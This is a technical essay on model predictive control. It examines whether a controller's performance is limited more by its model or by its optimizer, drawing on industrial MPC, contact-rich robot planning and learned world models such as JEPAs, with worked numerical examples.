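An empirical model mainly interpolates between the points in its test data, so feedback that works well within the tested range can fail outside it. Suppose a plant follows y = u² and engineers test it with inputs from 1 to 2. A straight line through the two end points has a slope of 3. Within the tested range the true slope runs from 2 to 4, so K/M, the ratio of the true slope to the model's, stays between 0.67 and 1.33 and feedback works well. At u = 3 the true slope is 6 and K/M reaches 2. For targets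 that need a larger input, the bias update diverges.

Neural networks, which fit flexible curves with many coefficients, can fail in a different way. Many are built from S-shaped functions that level off at both ends. The slope of tanh(u), for example, is 1 at u = 0 but only 0.01 at u = 3. Outside its training data, such a network predicts that the inputs have almost no effect, even if the plant responds as strongly as before. A controller without a move penalty then makes enormous moves to get any predicted effect, while one with a penalty hardly moves. An optimizer may also favour regions where a learned model's errors make the predicted results look better than the real ones.

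AspenTech's nonlinear product, Aspen Target, had a safeguard against this. Its model was the sum of a linear part and a neural network. As it ran, the program calculated a confidence index for the network's predictions. When the index indicated that they were unreliable, the program gradually turned the network off and relied on the linear part. The linear part also extrapolates outside the data and may be inaccurate there, but its gain does not fade to zero. If that gain has the right sign and is not far too small, feedback can correct the remaining error.

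Physical knowledge can make an empirical model safer too. Engineers sometimes know the sign or value of a gain and adjust the fitted model to match. In distillation, they often use the logarithm of a composition because the column responds more linearly on that scale.

Models derived entirely from physics and chemistry predict behaviour over a much wider range, but they generally cost more to develop. DOT Products' NOVA-NLC used such models, typically with 10 to 100 mass and energy balance equations. Engineers still had to estimate quantities such as heat transfer coefficients from data.

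### Models that age

A model can also become less accurate because the plant changes, for instance as a catalyst ages, even if the inputs stay within the tested range. Qin and Badgwell give no figures for how fast models deteriorate.

The single-loop rule suggests that many plants can change a good deal before control fails. Suppose a plant's gain starts equal to the model's and falls by 2% a month. After two years K/M is 0.62, and the controller is somewhat slower but still reaches its target. If the gain rises by 2% a month instead, K/M reaches 2 only after 35 months. In an ill-conditioned plant like the distillation column, a single gain changing by 2% a month would exceed the 2.9% limit within two months, although a real column's gains are unlikely to change separately.

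Feedback that compensates for an outdated model also makes the problem harder to notice. Operators who check only whether the outputs reach their targets may see nothing wrong for a long time. Prediction errors are better evidence, but disturbances cause them too. Faulty sensors make the cause even harder to identify, because most products around 2000 did not detect a sensor that drifted while its readings stayed within normal limits. Qin and Badgwell therefore list the lack of methods for recognizing a deteriorated model among the technology's weaknesses.

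Engineers can also make a model obsolete by retuning the simpler controllers that operate the valves. If they have a model of how the outputs respond to the actual flows, they may not need to repeat the plant test, because they can combine that model with a new one of how the flows respond to the flow targets.

In other cases engineers have to identify the plant again. Gevers describes a popular approach from the 1990s in which they collect data while the present controller runs, fit a new model, design a new controller and repeat. Industry adopted it quickly, partly because process engineers had never liked switching off their controllers for a test and partly because they already had plenty of data. But repeating these steps does not guarantee a stable loop, so engineers need to check each new controller before it takes over the plant.

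## When is the optimizer the limit?

Feedback makes up for faults in the plan as well as in the model. Because the controller replans at every interval, a plan slightly worse than the best one usually does little harm. Two of the products in the 1999 survey did not solve their quadratic programs exactly. On some plants, though, a weak solver finds no usable plan, even with a good model.

### Approximate solutions that were good enough

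Adersa's simplest product, PFC, just cuts back any input that exceeds its limit, while AspenTech's DMC-plus also recalculates the others. Suppose two inputs can each be at most 5, and the controller minimizes

(u₁ − 6)² + (u₂ − 2u₁ + 6)²

Without limits, the best value for both u₁ and u₂ is 6. Cutting both back to the limit of 5 gives a cost of 2. If the controller fixes only u₁ at 5 and recalculates, it gets 4 for u₂ and a cost of 1, which is the true minimum. But if it fixes u₂ first, it gets 5.6 for u₁, fixes that at 5 too, and ends with a cost of 2. An exact solver would then test whether releasing u₂ lowers the cost.

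Qin and Badgwell write that the loss from these shortcuts is hard to predict but that performance is typically acceptable. They give no measurements. They cite a textbook example in which a controller that left the limits out of its calculation did much worse than MPC when the limits were severe. They also find the shortcuts hard to justify in a refinery, where the solver has a minute to work.

Shortcuts like these are fairly safe because the problem is convex. On the straight line from any allowed plan to the best one, every plan is allowed and the cost never rises. A solver can therefore improve a rough answer in small steps, and once no small change lowers the cost, the plan is optimal.

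Rough planning can also be enough for a robot. In *Leaning Over to Reach Far-Away Objects* (2026), a robot braces itself while it leans, and its controller replans 34 times a second, trying only 20 candidate plans each time. This was enough because a faster controller steadied the joints between plans. Changing the objective made a large difference. The robot established and held a brace in 24 of 43 trials with six cost terms for bracing, and in all 15 trials with nine.

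### Longer horizons

In most of the surveyed linear products, solving time grew with the cube of the number of planned moves, so planning ten times as many moves would lengthen a one-second calculation to 17 minutes. A solver that exploits the problem's chain structure would need about 10 seconds.

The difference comes from how the software sets up the problem. The stacked equation in the first section, Y = Fx(k) + GU, eliminates the intermediate states but leaves a matrix in which every planned move interacts with every other. Solving equations with a full matrix of M rows takes about M³ operations. Keeping the states as unknowns makes the problem larger, but each interval is then linked only to its neighbours, so the solver can work through the intervals in order.

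Akbari and Greeff (2026), in *CUDAMPC*, describe a solver that divides the horizon into sections, works on them in parallel on a GPU and makes neighbouring sections match where they meet. They compared it with four other solvers on six simulated tasks, using the same dynamics, objectives and constraints wherever the other solvers supported them. Each solver used the longest horizon it could compute within the control interval.

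In a parking task, two established solvers for ordinary processors could plan 1.5 and 6 seconds ahead, and both settled on poor plans. The new solver planned 100 seconds ahead, and its average error was about 20% smaller. In another task, one controller had 100 milliseconds to compute each plan for steering ten agents past each other. One established solver stopped after 3.5 seconds without a valid plan. The other found a valid plan but took about 4.5 seconds, so the model was good enough to yield one, and computing time was the obstacle.

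A competing solver for graphics processors took 26 milliseconds, but it penalized collisions instead of forbidding them. The agents collided when the penalties were small, and blocked each other and stopped when the penalties were large. The new solver took 28 milliseconds and brought the agents through without collisions.

On three simpler tasks (a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a reversing truck with a trailer), the new solver performed slightly worse than the best established one, although it planned at least as far ahead. Akbari and Greeff suspect that the established solvers' greater precision outweighed the benefit of a longer horizon. Their results come from simulations of their own solver, but fit the general pattern that a long horizon is most useful when there are many constraints to anticipate.

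A faster solver can also improve a controller's response to disturbances, as it did in the case studies in *GATO* (2025). The paper's solver handles tens to hundreds of planning problems at once, 18 to 21 times faster than software on ordinary processors.

### On-off decisions

Some inputs, such as on-off switches, have no intermediate settings. A controller that plans 20 steps ahead for ten switches must choose among 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, possible sequences of settings. A computer that checked a billion billion sequences a second would need about 10⁴² seconds to check them all, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

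Solvers avoid checking most sequences by a method called branch and bound. Suppose three pumps deliver 2, 3 and 7 units, each pump is on or off, and the target is 6. The solver first drops the on-off requirement, so that every pump can run at any fraction of its capacity. This relaxed problem is convex and easy, but its answer may not be a usable plan. The solver then splits the problem in two:

| Largest pump | Best total in the relaxed problem | Smallest possible error |
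|---|---|---|
| On | 7, with the others off | 1 |
| Off | 5, with the others on | 1 |

Both answers happen to be valid on-off plans, so the solver doesn't need to split either branch again. It has covered all eight combinations with three easy calculations.

On a hard problem, branch and bound may have to examine a large share of the combinations, but a controller needs a solution by a fixed deadline. In *A Unifying Complexity-Certification Framework for Branch-and-Bound Algorithms*, Shoja, Axehill and Arnström (2025) calculate the worst case in advance, so that engineers know whether the solver will always finish in time.

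Designers can also reduce the number of on-off decisions. *Towards Real Time Control of Water Engineering* (2025) recommends fixing most of them in a slower calculation and leaving only a few to the fast controller. Fixing 190 of the 200 decisions leaves 1,024 combinations. *Real-Time Nonlinear Mixed-Integer Model Predictive Control With Horizon-Tail Relaxations* (2026) relaxes the later part of the horizon, which gives a speed advantage that grows with the length of the horizon. Approximating there is sensible because the controller will replan those steps anyway. But both methods may miss the best plan, and the loss is again hard to know beforehand.

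### Why contact is hard to plan

A nonconvex problem can have local minima, plans that no small change improves even though a very different plan would be better. Suppose a robot has to push a box to the right, but its fingertip is on the box's right side. The fingertip first has to move around to the left side, and the box doesn't move until it gets there. A solver that tests only small changes to the plan finds none that brings the box closer to its target, so it leaves the fingertip where it is.

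The physics of contact makes such problems common. Engineers write the rule for a contact as

0 ≤ λ ⟂ φ ≥ 0

where λ is the contact force and φ is the gap between the two surfaces. Neither can be negative, and at least one must be zero, because surfaces that don't touch exert no contact force on each other. A force of 2 with no gap is allowed, and so is a gap of 2 with no force. But halfway between them is a force of 1 acting across a gap of 1, which is impossible. In a convex problem, the point halfway between two allowed points is always allowed.

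The number of possibilities also grows quickly. If each of five contacts can be open, sticking or sliding at each of ten steps, there are 3⁵⁰ combinations, or about 7 × 10²³. Walking robots have the same difficulty because their feet repeatedly touch and leave the ground. *Control of Legged Robots using Model Predictive Optimized Path Integral* (2025) notes that gradient-based methods struggle with these abrupt changes. It favours sampling, in which the controller simulates many random plans without needing gradients, but reports no consensus on which sampling method is best.

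A common optimizer is model predictive path integral control, or MPPI. It makes random changes to the current plan, simulates the results and averages the changed plans, giving much more weight to those with low costs. Averaging can fail when the good plans fall into two separate groups. If half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their average runs into it.

How a controller samples its random plans can decide whether it succeeds. *Sampling Strategy Design for Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026) compares several sampling methods on a simulated four-legged robot that has to get over a large box. The robot never succeeded when the controller made ordinary random changes at every step. It succeeded every time when the controller drew four random points and joined them with a smooth curve, which also cut computing time per plan from 33 to 23 milliseconds. All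 the methods worked on flat ground.

Smooth changes probably help because a leg needs a sustained movement to get onto a box, and independent changes largely cancel out. Twenty random pushes of +1 or −1 typically add up to about 4.5 in one direction or the other, while one random push held for 20 steps adds up to 20.

More computing power does not remove every limit. Lee points out that graphics processors make sampling practical but can't make up for an inaccurate model, samples that miss the good plans, or delays in carrying them out. *Real-World Deployment of Massively Parallel Sampling-Based MPC for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) reports a related difficulty with a robot that pushes a T-shaped block. Simulating contact accurately requires small time steps, but these took too long to compute on the real robot, so the experimenters used a shorter horizon and larger steps, which made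 the model coarser. In the same trials, MPPI often avoided touching the block.

### What a better search changed on real robots

Two experiments with a robot arm kept the physical description of the objects the same and changed how the controller searched for a plan. In *Approximating Global Contact-Implicit MPC via Sampling and Local Complementarity*, Venkatesh, Bianchini and colleagues (2025) had the arm push objects into randomly chosen positions with a ball-shaped fingertip. They started from an existing solver that plans contacts only near the fingertip's current position. They report that this solver alone fails "essentially 100% of the time" on these tasks, for the same reason as the solver with the box.

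The controller runs the same solver from three fingertip positions at once, including the current one, and compares their predicted costs, with a penalty added for travel. If another position is clearly better, or if the object has stopped getting closer to its target, the arm moves the fingertip to another position without touching anything and continues from there. The controller repeats this process 8 to 12 times a second.

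With this addition, the arm brought a jack, an object made of crossed rods, to within 2 centimetres and about 6 degrees of 67 targets. Venkatesh and colleagues count no failures, although each of the four runs ended when the arm reached a safety limit. In simulation, the controller reached all 26 of its targets. A simpler version, which moved to a random position whenever it was stuck, reached 32 of 50. Random moves therefore helped by themselves, but comparing predicted costs helped more.

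The experiment does not fully separate the effects of the model from those of the solver. The local solver uses a simplified model of contact that is accurate only near its starting point, so changing the starting point also changes the simplified model. But a more accurate model was not enough either. A sampling controller with a fuller physics simulation reached 34 simulated targets, but it took about twice as long on average and exceeded the arm's speed, torque or workspace limits in 25 cases. Venkatesh and colleagues caution that such comparisons depend on tuning.

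*Push Anything* (Bui, Gao and colleagues, 2025) then made the local solver faster so that the arm could push several objects at once. The old solver alternated between finding a plan that obeyed the equations of motion and adjusting that plan to obey the contact rule. The second step was slow because the contacts affected one another, so the solver had to search through combinations of them.

The new solver treats the gap at each contact as a separate unknown. The first step keeps the gaps consistent with the motion, so the second step can handle each contact separately. If the first step gives a force of 3 and a gap of 1, and both are weighted equally, the nearest allowed pair is a force of 3 and a gap of 0. With four objects, the second step averaged 0.007 milliseconds instead of 44. The first step slowed from 5 milliseconds to 10, so the two together took about a fifth as long as before.

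The arm succeeded in 700 of 701 trials with one object, 100 of 102 with two, 60 of 62 with three and 50 of 63 with four. To keep up with the extra contacts, the experimenters cut the horizon from 15 steps for two objects to 7 for three or four. They did not run the old solver on the real tasks with several objects, so the claim that it could not have handled them rests on its solving times. The old solver's second step once took more than 1.2 seconds in a test with three objects.

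The model in these trials used a scanned shape for each of the 33 objects but gave them all the same mass and inertia. Feedback evidently made up for much of the resulting error. Bui and colleagues expect a more varied set of objects to require a controller that learns or adapts its model, so the model could become the limit again.

### What a terminal cost does for a short horizon

A controller that can't afford a long horizon can add a term for everything that happens after it. This terminal cost depends on the state at the end of the plan:

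J = ℓ(x₀, u₀) + … + ℓ(x_{N−1}, u_{N−1}) + V(x_N)

Here ℓ is the cost of one interval and V estimates the cost of all later intervals. If V is exact, a horizon of one interval gives the same first move as an infinite one.

Take a plant that follows x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k), with a cost of x² + u² in each interval. A controller that plans one interval ahead without a terminal cost minimizes x² + u², and since x is already fixed, it chooses u = 0 and never moves. For this plant the exact terminal cost is 1.618x². The controller then minimizes

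x² + u² + 1.618(x + u)²

and chooses u = −0.618x, which is the best move for an infinite horizon. The estimate doesn't have to be exact. With a terminal cost of x², the controller chooses u = −0.5x, and its total cost is only about 3% above the minimum.

A terminal constraint can do a similar job. In the first section, a car 9 metres from a wall moved 4 metres per interval, and a controller that planned one interval ahead braked too late. At a speed of v metres per interval, stopping takes v(v − 1)/2 metres. If a terminal constraint requires every plan to end with at least that much room, the controller brakes at once, because without braking the car would end the interval 5 metres from the wall and need 6 to stop.

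Two industrial products, DMC-plus and Shell's SMOC, used a version of this idea by penalizing the difference between the last planned input and its steady target. For a stable plant, a large enough penalty has nearly the same effect as requiring the plan to end at that steady state. If a plan still ended far from that state, DMC-plus switched itself off.

For a linear plant without limits, engineers can calculate the terminal cost V exactly with standard methods. For a robot that makes and breaks contact, V must give the cost of the best future from every state, including those where the fingertip is on the wrong side of the box. Calculating it exactly means solving the long planning problem for all those states in advance. An approximate terminal cost can save much of the computation during operation, but constructing it still takes work beforehand.

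### Where predictive control spread first

Few plants in the industrial record were this difficult to plan for. About 98% of the applications in the 1999 survey used linear models, which usually lead to convex problems, and most were in industries where the solver had about a minute. Qin and Badgwell think computation probably kept the nonlinear applications small. On-off decisions were also rare, since real-time MPC "has classically been limited to continuous optimization", according to *Towards Real Time Control of Water Engineering*.

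Engineers who say the model is the hard part are mostly describing plants where the solver already worked. When no solver could find a plan in time, there was usually no MPC project to report on, so engineers' reports understate how hard search can be.

Some of the solver's limits also show up as faults in the model. An engineer who fits a linear model to a nonlinear plant accepts some model error to keep the optimization problem convex, and therefore easier to solve. When the resulting controller performs badly away from its usual operating point, people blame the model, although a better solver might have allowed a better model.

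The record may understate the difficulty of identification too, because it also leaves out plants that were too dangerous to test or that changed too quickly for a model to stay accurate. We therefore can't tell from it which difficulty is greater across all possible plants. It does show that where planning was easy, most of the remaining effort went into the model.

Board games are the opposite extreme. The rules of chess are an exact model that nobody has to identify, and only the opponent's choices are uncertain. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so the next ten moves, five by each player, can be played in roughly 3 × 10¹⁵ ways. Chess programs of the 1950s used the same rules as IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, but they played poorly. The improvement came from faster computers, better search and better scoring of the positions where the search stopped.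 That scoring serves the same purpose as a terminal cost in model predictive control.

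## Does the pattern hold when the model is a trained neural network?

Chess programs had an exact model and needed better search, but a robot that plans from camera images has no exact model and often faces a hard search as well. AI researchers call a learned model of how an environment responds to actions a world model. The robot's world model is usually a neural network trained on recorded data, and it may poorly predict the results of actions that the data didn't include.

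Experiments that change only the model or only the search show that both matter. On some tasks the model limits performance, as it probably did in many refineries. On others, the search misses plans that the model would have scored highest. The search also affects how good the model has to be, because it determines which actions the model must predict the outcomes of.

### One controller, two models

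Valábek, Horváthová and Klaučo (2025), in *Deep Koopman Economic Model Predictive Control of a Pasteurisation Unit*, kept a controller the same and changed its model. The controller runs a laboratory unit that has to heat a liquid to about 73 degrees. It sets two pumps and a heater to minimize the cost of electricity, discarded product and abrupt input changes.

The researchers fitted both models to the same measurements from the real unit, about half an hour of them. One model came from N4SID, a standard identification method, and had three states. The other was a Koopman model, which uses a neural network to find extra quantities that make a nonlinear plant behave almost linearly. Take a plant that follows

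p(k+1) = 0.9p(k),  q(k+1) = 0.5q(k) + p(k)²

The square makes it nonlinear. But if r stands for p², then

r(k+1) = 0.81r(k),  q(k+1) = 0.5q(k) + r(k)

and all the equations are linear. With inputs the trick is usually only approximate. If an input u also raises p, for example, r depends on the product of p and u.

The Koopman model used 26 such quantities. Its average error on separate test data was 0.42 degrees, compared with 0.76 for the N4SID model. Because its equations are linear, the controller still solved a convex QP. Both models used the same solver, horizon, objective, limits and Kalman filter settings. Over four simulated hours, including a cold batch and a pump failure, the total cost was 8.207 with the N4SID model and 5.542 with the Koopman model, a reduction of 32%. Nearly three quarters of the saving came from discarding less product.

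However, the simulated plant was itself a Koopman network fitted to the same data. The winning controller therefore planned with a model very similar to the plant it controlled, which may have exaggerated its advantage. The simulation matched the test data closely, with an average error of 0.055 degrees, but Valábek and colleagues have not yet tested the controller on the real unit.

The neural network's role was limited to finding a better linear model during training. While the controller runs, a Kalman filter estimates the 26 quantities, so both controllers plan with ordinary linear models.

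### Models from little data

Neural networks often need more data than simpler models. In *Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics for model predictive control*, Kaiser, Kutz and Brunton (2017) compared a linear model, a small neural network and a method called SINDy under the same controller. SINDy starts with a library of candidate terms, such as products and squares of the variables. It fits a coefficient for every term, deletes the terms with small coefficients and refits the rest, and repeats this until the list stops changing.

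One of the simulated plants was a population of prey (x₁) and predators (x₂):

dx₁/dt = 0.5x₁ − 0.025x₁x₂
dx₂/dt = −0.5x₂ + 0.005x₁x₂ + u

The controller could add or remove predators. With 14 or more noise-free samples, SINDy gave better control than the best model of either of the other two types, including a neural network trained on 1,000 samples. In a separate test, the neural network controlled the system about as well as SINDy, but planning with it took 37 times as long. But SINDy had an advantage because its library contained the exact terms of the true equations, so it only had to select them.

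The linear model poorly predicted the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, but the controller stabilized it. The controller planned only 0.1 time units ahead before replanning, so prediction errors had little time to grow.

Williams, Kutz and Manohar (2024), in *Reservoir computing for system identification and predictive control with limited data*, made the test harder because even very poor models can work with short plans. Their controllers planned 50 steps ahead and carried out 20 of them before replanning. They compared LSTMs, a common type of network for sequences, with echo state networks of 1,000 units. The connections between units in an echo state network are random and fixed, and training changes only the output weights. Fitting those weights is a least-squares problem with a single best solution, while gradient training of an LSTM can settle on a poor solution.

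| Simulated plant | Average control cost, LSTM | Average control cost, echo state network |
|---|---|---|
| Masses on springs | 158 | 159 |
| Chemical reactor | 326 | 326 |
| Two water tanks | 399 | 363 |
| Lorenz system | 1,050 | 1,042 |
| Flow past a cylinder | Control failed | Followed its targets |

On the reactor, the echo state networks predicted better than the LSTMs at every noise level and with every amount of data, but they did not improve control. On the Lorenz system, the two kinds of network had similar average control performance, but performance varied much more among the 32 LSTMs than among the 32 echo state networks. Some LSTM controllers could not hold the system at a point that the training data never came near. Better prediction made little difference to control when both models were good enough, but it made a large difference on the plants where the LSTM was not.

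### How a robot plans with a world model

The world models in most of the following experiments have two parts. An encoder turns a camera image into a list of numbers, called an encoding, and a predictor uses the current encoding and an action to predict the next encoding. Many of these models are joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, which learn to predict encodings instead of pixels. The user sets the task with an image of the goal.

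A common planner is the cross-entropy method:

1. Encode the current image and the goal image.
2. Draw a few hundred random action sequences.
3. Predict the encoding at the end of each sequence.
4. Score each sequence by the squared distance between that encoding and the goal's.
5. Keep the best few, then draw new sequences around their average with the same spread.
6. After a set number of rounds, carry out the start of the resulting plan, take a new image and begin again.

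This is model predictive control with a different model and solver, and changing the task requires changing only one image. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes the same cycle and points out that an agent with a reusable world model could plan in new situations without retraining.

The cross-entropy method can stop too early. Suppose the cost is (u − 5)², and each round tries the mean and the values 0.6 and 1.2 standard deviations on either side of it. Starting from a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.5, the first round tries −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3. The best two are 1.5 and 3, so the new mean is 2.25 and the new standard deviation is 0.75. The next means are 2.93, 3.13 and 3.19. The spread shrinks so fast that the search settles near 3.2, even though the cost is convex and its minimum is at 5. Practical versions draw far more samples, but they can get stuck for the same reason.

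### Plans the search missed and plans the model misjudged

In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated failures of the search from failures of the model. They used tasks with a known solution, usually from a recorded demonstration, and scored that solution with the world model. If the solution scored better than every plan the search had tried, they blamed the search, because the planner would have chosen the solution if the search had tried it. If a failed plan scored at least as well, they blamed the model.

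They tested three world models. DINO-WM predicts the features of a pretrained image network. JEPA-WM comes from Terver and colleagues, who studied how encoders, predictors and planners affect success. V-JEPA-2-AC, from Assran and colleagues, has a billion parameters and was trained on recordings of real robots. On the block-pushing tasks, the planner scored 300 sequences in each of 30 rounds, for a total of 9,000 per plan.

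| Simulated task | World model | Solved | Failures due to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | DINO-WM | 62 of 96 | 29 of 34 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | JEPA-WM | 68 of 96 | 23 of 28 |
| Getting through a door in a wall | DINO-WM | 39 of 64 | 19 of 25 |
| Moving objects with a robot arm | DINO-WM | 45 of 112 | 0 of 67 |
| Moving objects with a robot arm | JEPA-WM | 27 of 112 | 0 of 85 |
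| Reaching and picking in a kitchen | DINO-WM | 75 of 90 | 0 of 15 |
| Reaching and picking in a kitchen | V-JEPA-2-AC | 80 of 90 | 0 of 10 |

The search was usually at fault on the two flat, simple tasks, and the model was always at fault on the three-dimensional ones. With the robot arm, the encoder and the goal distance worked well. When Jia and colleagues applied them to images of the actual outcomes, a successful plan scored better than a failed one 94% of the time, but this fell to 54%, barely better than guessing, when they used the predicted outcomes. The fault lay in the model's predictions of what the actions would do, even though its training data had included these kinds of task.

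A search four times as large raised the number of block-pushing tasks solved from 62 to 70 with DINO-WM and from 68 to 70 with JEPA-WM. On the robot-arm tasks, the larger search with DINO-WM found plans with a lower predicted cost for 108 of 112 tasks, but the number solved fell from 45 to 43. With JEPA-WM, the number of arm tasks solved rose from 27 to 34, which could be chance.

The robots in these comparisons carried out each plan to the end without taking a new image. Feedback would probably have corrected some of the model's errors, so the test is harder than normal operation.

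Jia and colleagues also made the model worse while keeping the block-pushing task and the planner the same. They stored the predictor's numbers with fewer bits, and they started the search from similar demonstrations to help it find good plans:

| Precision of the predictor | Solved with DINO-WM, of 96 | Solved with JEPA-WM, of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 86 | 85 |
| 6 bits | 57 | 85 |
| 5 bits | 44 | 86 |
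| 4 bits | 6 | 67 |
| 3 bits | 0 | 1 |

JEPA-WM lost no performance at 5 bits, so it was more accurate than it needed to be, but both planners failed when the model was bad enough. Averaging the 30 most similar demonstrations and carrying out the result, without a model, solved 53 of the 96 tasks. Planning was better than this copying only when the model was good.

With the robot arm, copying solved 127 of 168 new tasks, compared with 100 and 102 for planning from demonstrations. But the demonstrations had to match the position where the hand should end up. Without that information, copying solved only 13.

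### Why a search finds the model's mistakes

A planner picks the plan with the best predicted outcome, but a prediction can look good because the plan is good or because the model is wrong about it. The more plans the search tries, the more likely it is to come across a large error.

Suppose every plan has a real cost of 1, and the model's errors are random with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest predicted cost is then typically about 0.85 among 10 plans, 0.75 among 100 and 0.61 among 10,000. If we add a better plan, with a real cost of 0.7 that the model predicts exactly, the planner will usually choose it over 100 others. With 10,000 others, it will almost always choose a plan whose cost the model has underestimated. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. A larger search also finds more good plans, so it isn't always harmful, but it helps less as the model's errors grow.

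Some planners improve a plan by following the slope of the predicted cost, and a model accurate enough to compare two plans can still give them the wrong direction. Suppose the real cost is (u − 1)² and the model adds an error of 0.1 sin(20u). The error is never larger than 0.1, so the model still ranks u = 1 far ahead of u = 0. But at u = 0.6 the real cost has a slope of −0.8 and the error has a slope of about +1.7. The predicted cost therefore slopes upward at about +0.9, and the search reduces u, moving away from the best value of 1.

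*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot's world model has three levels, and the upper ones choose subgoals for the ones below. At 720 points, the researchers ran a gradient search for up to 90 steps and carried out the resulting plans. The average real error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps and was 23.4 after 90. The gap between the real and predicted error nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7, because most of the extra computation lowered the predicted error without lowering the real one.

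The same model was more useful for choosing among ordinary plans. It picked the best of eight action sequences from the training data 27% of the time, and the best of eight gradient search results 12% of the time. A random choice would be right 12.5% of the time.

Liu and colleagues therefore trained a second network to propose plans and used the unchanged world model to choose among them:

| Planner | Success in the maze | Computation per episode, in trillions of operations |
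|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 67.6% | 131 |
| One proposed plan, with no choice | 44.7% | 0.25 |
| World model chooses among many proposals | 78.7% | 1.6 |
| Fewer proposals, each improved by five gradient steps | 89.1% | 5.1 |

The world model clearly contributed, since choosing among proposals worked much better than taking the first one. The gradient search also hadn't made full use of the model. Three runs of that search with the same model on the same 50 tasks solved 68%, 80% and 68%, but together they solved 92%.

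However, part of what looks like the proposal network's skill at searching is knowledge of the environment. The network had learned from the world model's training data which actions tend to lead where, and the researchers trained a new one for every world model. A QP solver contains no such knowledge of a plant. On a task with a robot arm and a cube, single proposals succeeded every time without the world model choosing among them, while gradient search succeeded about half the time.

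### Accurate predictions that don't help

Researchers usually train a model to minimize its average prediction error, but a planner needs it to rank plans correctly. Lambert and colleagues called this problem objective mismatch in 2020. Suppose two plans have real costs of 1.0 and 1.1. A model that predicts 1.06 and 1.04 is off by only 0.06 on each but picks the worse plan, while one that predicts 2.0 and 2.1 is off by 1 on each but picks the better plan. Engineers have the same concern when they fit a model for a particular controller.

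With world models, the mismatch can also arise in the encoding. The planner measures the distance between two encodings, so a coordinate that varies little has little effect on that distance. Suppose 99 coordinates describe the background and each has a variance of 1, while one gives a block's position and has a variance of 0.01. The block accounts for about one ten-thousandth of the average squared distance. Another program could read the block's position exactly by multiplying that coordinate by 10, but the position would barely affect the planner's choices.

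Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, found this problem in LeWorldModel, a small model that learns its encoder from scratch. On the block-pushing task, the distance between two encodings had a rank correlation of only 0.13 with the real difference between the two situations, compared with 0.70 for DINO-WM. They added a training term that rewards agreement between the two measures, then tested the old and new models with two versions of the cross-entropy method on five tasks. Average success rose in all ten combinations of method and task, by between 0.3 and 11.7 percentage points.

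For comparison, they trained another version to make the real positions easy to read from the encoding. On the cube task, that version cut the prediction error by 25% and raised success from 64.3% to 68.4%. The version with better distances cut the error by less than 1% but raised success to 70.8%, so lower prediction error was a poor guide to which model would plan better. But good distances weren't enough by themselves. On the block-pushing task, DINO-WM had much better distances than LeWorldModel but predicted less accurately, and it succeeded 51.7% of the time, compared with 63.9% for LeWorldModel.

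The training term requires the true positions of the objects, which are easy to get in a simulator but harder with a real robot. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) describes a remedy that needs only the recorded actions. Training also requires the model to predict from its encodings which action the robot took, so the encodings have to represent the small part of the image that the robot moves. When the planner used the cross-entropy method, average success on the pushing tasks rose from 0.3% to 34.8%. The original model had given every plan almost the same score, so the planner had little basis for choosing between them.

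*Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) reports a more serious fault, in which the encoder leaves out physical quantities that the planner needs, so no planner can recover them from the encoding.

### Models trained on many systems

Refinery engineers have to identify almost every new plant. A model that had already learned from many systems might need only a short record of a new system's behavior, or none.

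Jia and colleagues tested V-JEPA-2-AC, which had learned from real robots, in a simulated kitchen without further training. It solved 80 of 90 tasks, but standing still solved 69. On the 23 tasks that a plan of zero actions failed, planning from demonstrations solved 12, while averaging the demonstrations solved 21.

In an unfamiliar simulated kitchen, the network's encoder could still distinguish good results from bad ones, but its predictor was unreliable about where actions would lead. On a separate set of kitchen tasks, the goal distance ranked a successful outcome above a failed one 97% of the time when it used the actual final image, but only 38% of the time, worse than guessing, when it used the predicted outcome. A simulated kitchen differs from a real one in appearance and physics, so these results may understate how well the model would do with a new real robot.

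Forgione and colleagues study models that learn from many systems in advance and then identify a new one from a short record. Such a model can only be as general as the systems it learned from. Suppose it has learned from simulated water tanks that follow

y(k+1) = ay(k) + 0.5u(k)

where a differs from tank to tank but every heater has the same strength. A new tank cools from 10 degrees to 8 with its heater off. This one change is enough to show that a is 0.8, and the model can then predict the effect of any heater setting.

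If the new tank's heater is only half as strong, the record looks the same, and the model predicts twice the true effect. Feedback would correct that error. But if the new tank's input cooled the water, the model would predict an effect with the wrong sign, which feedback would not correct. Varying the input during the recording would reveal the difference, but a model trained on only one heater strength may not have learned to use that information. Pretraining can shorten the test on each new plant, but somebody has to know enough about future plants to choose the right systems to train on.

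## Can a controller be competent without an explicit model?

Some controllers, including the most common one in industry, have no explicit model. Their success would count against the claim that a planner's competence lies mostly in its model, unless they contain the same knowledge in another form. Most contain some of that knowledge, but a controller that serves only one kind of goal can work with very little.

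### The PID loop

A PID controller sets its input from the error e, the target minus the measurement:

u(k) = K_P e(k) + K_I [e(0) + … + e(k)] + K_D [e(k) − e(k−1)]

A PID controller has a proportional term that responds to the present error, an integral term that responds to the accumulated error, and a derivative term that responds to the change in the error. The derivative term reduces the correction when the error is already shrinking fast. An engineer chooses the gain for each term, and the controller does not predict how the system will behave.

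The heated tank from the first section needs a heater setting of 4 to stay at 10 degrees. With K_P = 1 and no other terms, the heater would be off at 10 degrees, so the water settles at about 7.1. Adding K_I = 0.2 removes the gap. The accumulated error keeps growing as long as any error remains, so the loop can settle only when the error is zero. The program has to stop accumulating error while the heater is at its limit. The same gains bring the larger tank to exactly 10 degrees, while the predictive controller with the wrong tank's numbers settled at 10.34.

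The bias update works in much the same way. On a plant that settles within one interval, it amounts to an integral controller with a gain of 1/M, where M is the model's gain. In that case, the predictive controller uses only one number from its model, which an engineer could find by trial and error.

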